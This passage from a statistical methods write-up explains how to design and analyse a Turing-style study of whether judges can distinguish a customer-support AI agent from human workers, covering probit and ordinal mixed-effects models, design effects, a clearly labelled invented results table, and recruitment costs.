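z(P) = β₀ + β₁H

P is the probability that a judge answers "human". H is +½ if the partner is human and −½ if it is the AI. For a human partner, the right side is β₀ + ½β₁, which equals z(hit rate). For the AI, it is β₀ − ½β₁, which equals z(false-alarm rate). Subtracting the second from the first gives β₁ = d′. Averaging them gives β₀ = −c.

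The study needs a longer version:

z(P) = β₀ + β₁H + β₂W + β₃HW + β₄Q + β₅HQ + β₆L + β₇HL + uⱼ + vⱼH + wₖ

- W is 1 for warned judges, Q is 1 for those who heard that a quarter of the partners were AIs, and L is 1 for long chats. Otherwise they are 0, so β₁ is the d′ of unwarned judges in short chats and −β₀ is their criterion.
- β₂, β₄ and β₆ move the cut-off. If β₂ is negative, warned judges answer "human" less often to people and AIs alike.
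- β₃, β₅ and β₇ are interactions, and they change d′. If β₃ is 0.3, a warning widens the gap between people and the AI by 0.3.
- uⱼ is judge j's personal leaning towards "human", and vⱼ is the difference between that judge's d′ and the average.
- wₖ is how human comparator k seems, compared with the average comparator. Some people come across as robotic whatever they write.

The last three terms are random effects. The regression assumes that each follows a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. For the tested agent, w is zero because the claim is about this agent, not AI agents in general. A general claim would require many agents, each with its own w.

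In the statistics program R, the model is one line:

```
says_human ~ H * (W + Q + L) + (1 + H | judge) + (0 + person | partner)
```

Here "person" is 1 for human partners and 0 for the AI. The R packages lme4 and brms can both fit the model. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a 2025 study of perception, used lme4 for a similar model and left out individual differences in an effect when the software warned that the data couldn't support them. With only four chats per judge, this design may have to leave out vⱼ for the same reason.

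The model estimates all judges together, so a judge who called every partner human doesn't produce infinite values or require a correction. The data can also include judges who left after two chats.

To use the six-step ratings, the researchers replace the probit regression with an ordinal one, which has a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring steps. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* did this with three levels of confidence, which gave one d′ and two cut-offs. Six steps give five cut-offs, and the middle one, between "AI" and "human", serves as the criterion.

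β₁ describes an average judge talking to an average comparator, and it usually differs somewhat from the d′ calculated from the overall percentages. The margin of 0.25 came from accuracy across all judges and partners. For the equivalence test, the researchers should therefore average the model's predicted probabilities over judges and comparators, and calculate d′ from those averages.

In a three-party version, the regression predicts whether the judge picks the human:

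z(probability of a right choice) = β₀ + β₁S + uⱼ + wₖ

S is +½ if the human is on the left and −½ if on the right, so β₁ measures a preference for one side. The intercept β₀ is d′/√2.

### Repeated judges and repeated partners

Four chats with one judge provide less information than one chat with each of four judges, because someone who is good at spotting AIs will tend to be right repeatedly. If ρ is the correlation between the correctness of any two verdicts by the same judge, and each judge has m chats, the number of chats has to grow by the

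design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With four chats and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.1, or 1.3. If the chats were independent, the study would need about 1,290 of them for an 80% chance of confirming the claim when the true d′ is zero. Multiplying by 1.3 raises this to about 1,680 chats. The researchers should check the assumed correlation of 0.1 in the pilot.

Analysing the chats as if they were independent would make the standard errors too small by a factor of √1.3, or 1.14. A 95% confidence interval would then contain the true value only 91% of the time. Giving each judge more chats is a poor way to save on recruitment, because with 20 chats each the design effect would be 2.9.

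Human comparators also take part in more than one chat. If each handles four, again with a correlation of 0.1, the total rises from 1,680 to about 1,800. Hiring 20 good support workers and having each handle more than 50 chats would raise the design effect above 6, and the 1,050 chats with humans would provide only about as much information as 170 independent ones.

In *A tutorial for deception detection analysis*, a notebook that accompanies their paper, Vuorre and Zloteanu (2023) analysed 4,240 verdicts by 106 simulated judges on 40 video clips, half of them lies, with numbers modelled on a real experiment. When the regression allowed only for differences between judges, the 95% interval for d′ ran from −0.09 to 0.10. Allowing for differences between clips as well widened it to −0.38 to 0.37. Forty clips are too few to tell whether people can detect lies, even though the narrower interval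 seems to show that they can't. More judges watching the same clips would hardly help.

In the three-party games, Jones and Bergen tested each AI's win rate as if the games were independent. This matters little for the judges, since each was meant to meet a given AI only once. But a human partner could face the same AI several times, which may have made the intervals around the win rates slightly too narrow.

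Group conversations produce even more dependence. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 AI agents into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. They went by neutral names and didn't know how many in the room were human. After each chat everyone, including the AIs, said which of the others they thought were human, then moved to a new room.

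This design is efficient because every participant is both judge and partner, and each room produces 12 verdicts. But all 12 concern the same conversation. If the correlation between any two were 0.1, the 12 together would give less information than six independent verdicts, so the regression would need another random effect, for the room. Participants also had more evidence about the AIs than about the people, since each AI sent about 3.5 times as many messages as each person. The design suits a claim about forums or group chats, but it would be a poor model of a support chat, where one person asks for help and the other gives it.

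### A specimen table

Di Maio and colleagues report that the human judges were 72.1% accurate. They compare this with 12.5%, the chance of identifying all the humans in a room by guessing, but the accuracy appears to count verdicts on individual partners. They also report that judges recognised 65.8% of the humans and that half of the partners judged human were human. If all three figures count individual partners, only 28% of the partners were human, and someone who always answered "AI" would also have been right 72% of the time. The judges could still tell humans from AIs better than chance, because the same figures imply that they called only about 25% of the AIs human, compared with 65.8% of the humans, which gives a d′ of about 1.07.

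With a good results table, readers don't have to do this reconstruction. **All numbers in the table below are invented.** "Spread" is the standard deviation of the cut-off across judges, and ± marks 95% intervals.

| AI and prompt | Warning | Share of AIs | Minutes | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested agent, prompt 3 of 5 | No | 50% | 5 | 84% | 80% | 0.15 ± 0.44 | −0.92 ± 0.21 | 0.5 |
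| Same | No | 50% | 15 | 82% | 75% | 0.23 ± 0.42 | −0.80 ± 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Same | Yes | 50% | 5 | 66% | 60% | 0.16 ± 0.38 | −0.33 ± 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Same | Yes | 50% | 15 | 68% | 53% | 0.38 ± 0.38 | −0.28 ± 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Same | Yes | 25% | 5 | 76% | 71% | 0.15 ± 0.47 | −0.63 ± 0.23 | 0.6 |
| Same | Yes | 25% | 15 | 77% | 66% | 0.32 ± 0.46 | −0.57 ± 0.23 | 0.5 |
| Moderately hard AI, plain prompt | All | All | All | 76% | 56% | 0.54 ± 0.25 | −0.42 ± 0.15 | 0.5 |
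| Scripted bot, no prompt | All | All | All | 76% | 20% | 1.54 ± 0.38 | 0.07 ± 0.20 | 0.5 |

The average d′ for the tested agent is 0.23, with a 90% interval from 0.09 to 0.38. The interval extends beyond 0.25, so the company can't claim that people are unable to tell its agent from a person. It also excludes zero, so judges have some ability to tell the two apart, though probably not much. They detected both of the other AIs, so the study was able to find differences.

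In the groups with an even mix, the warning moved c by 0.55 (± 0.20) and d′ by only 0.08 (± 0.40). Warned judges caught 43% of the AIs instead of 22%, but they also mistook about twice as many people for AIs. The cut-off clearly moved, but d′ may also have changed, because the interval for its change includes both a sizeable gain and a sizeable loss. Longer chats raised d′ by 0.16 (± 0.35), which is similarly uncertain.

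The percentages belong in the table next to d′ because the two measures can lead to different descriptions of the same result. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed 14 lie-detection experiments with 32,776 judgments. Accuracy and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated, yet the same performance could look poor as a percentage but substantially better than chance statistically.

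### Costs and objections

In their three-party study, Jones and Bergen paid Prolific workers $13.75 for about 50 minutes (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025 preprint). About 76% of participants finished all four of their games as judge, and the published data show that the Prolific workers judged 3.6 games each on average. At that rate, the support study would need to recruit 500 judges to get 1,800 chats. The judges and comparators together would work about 800 hours, which would cost about $13,000 at the same hourly pay, excluding bonuses, platform fees and the pilot.

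Testing the same claim in a single cell would still take about 400 judges, because the narrow margin requires a large sample. Using six cells adds only 50 judges, although the longer chats also add about $4,000 in pay. The study would reliably detect a change in d′ from the warning only if the change were about 0.55 or more, and detecting a change of 0.25 would take over 2,000 judges. It could detect smaller shifts in the cut-off, of about 0.3. The researchers shouldn't try to test whether the warning's effect depends on chat length. A company that cares about only one condition should assign all its judges to that condition.

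The artificial task is a more serious problem. Judges disputing an invented double charge aren't worried about their own money, and paid participants may suspect a trick even without a warning. The bonus for solved problems helps only a little. Real customers would be better judges, but hiding the AI from them raises ethical problems and, in the EU, may conflict with the duty to disclose it. The human comparators at least reveal some of the distortion, because general suspicion shifts the criterion c.

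The tested model may also become unavailable before the results come out, as GPT-4.5 did. Researchers can't prevent this when they test a commercial model, but they can publish the transcripts and exact prompts for new judges to read. They can also keep a copy of the moderately hard AI so later studies can use it to check whether judges have changed.

A team that has the resources for only three elements should keep the human comparators, a margin with enough judges to test it, and the moderately hard AI. The team can't calculate d′ without comparators, and a failure to find a difference means little if the study has too few judges or lacks a moderately hard AI. Graded ratings and preregistration require almost no extra resources, so the team can keep them too.

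The team can save the most money by widening the margin. With a margin of 10 points, a single condition and five-minute chats, about 100 judges are enough for 400 chats: 200 with people, 140 with the tested agent and 60 with the moderately hard AI. That AI should be a little easier to detect, with a d′ of about 0.7, because 60 chats would often be too few to detect a smaller d′. This version costs about $2,000 before bonuses, fees and the pilot. It can show whether people are within 10 points of chance, but it can't support a claim that they are within 5.
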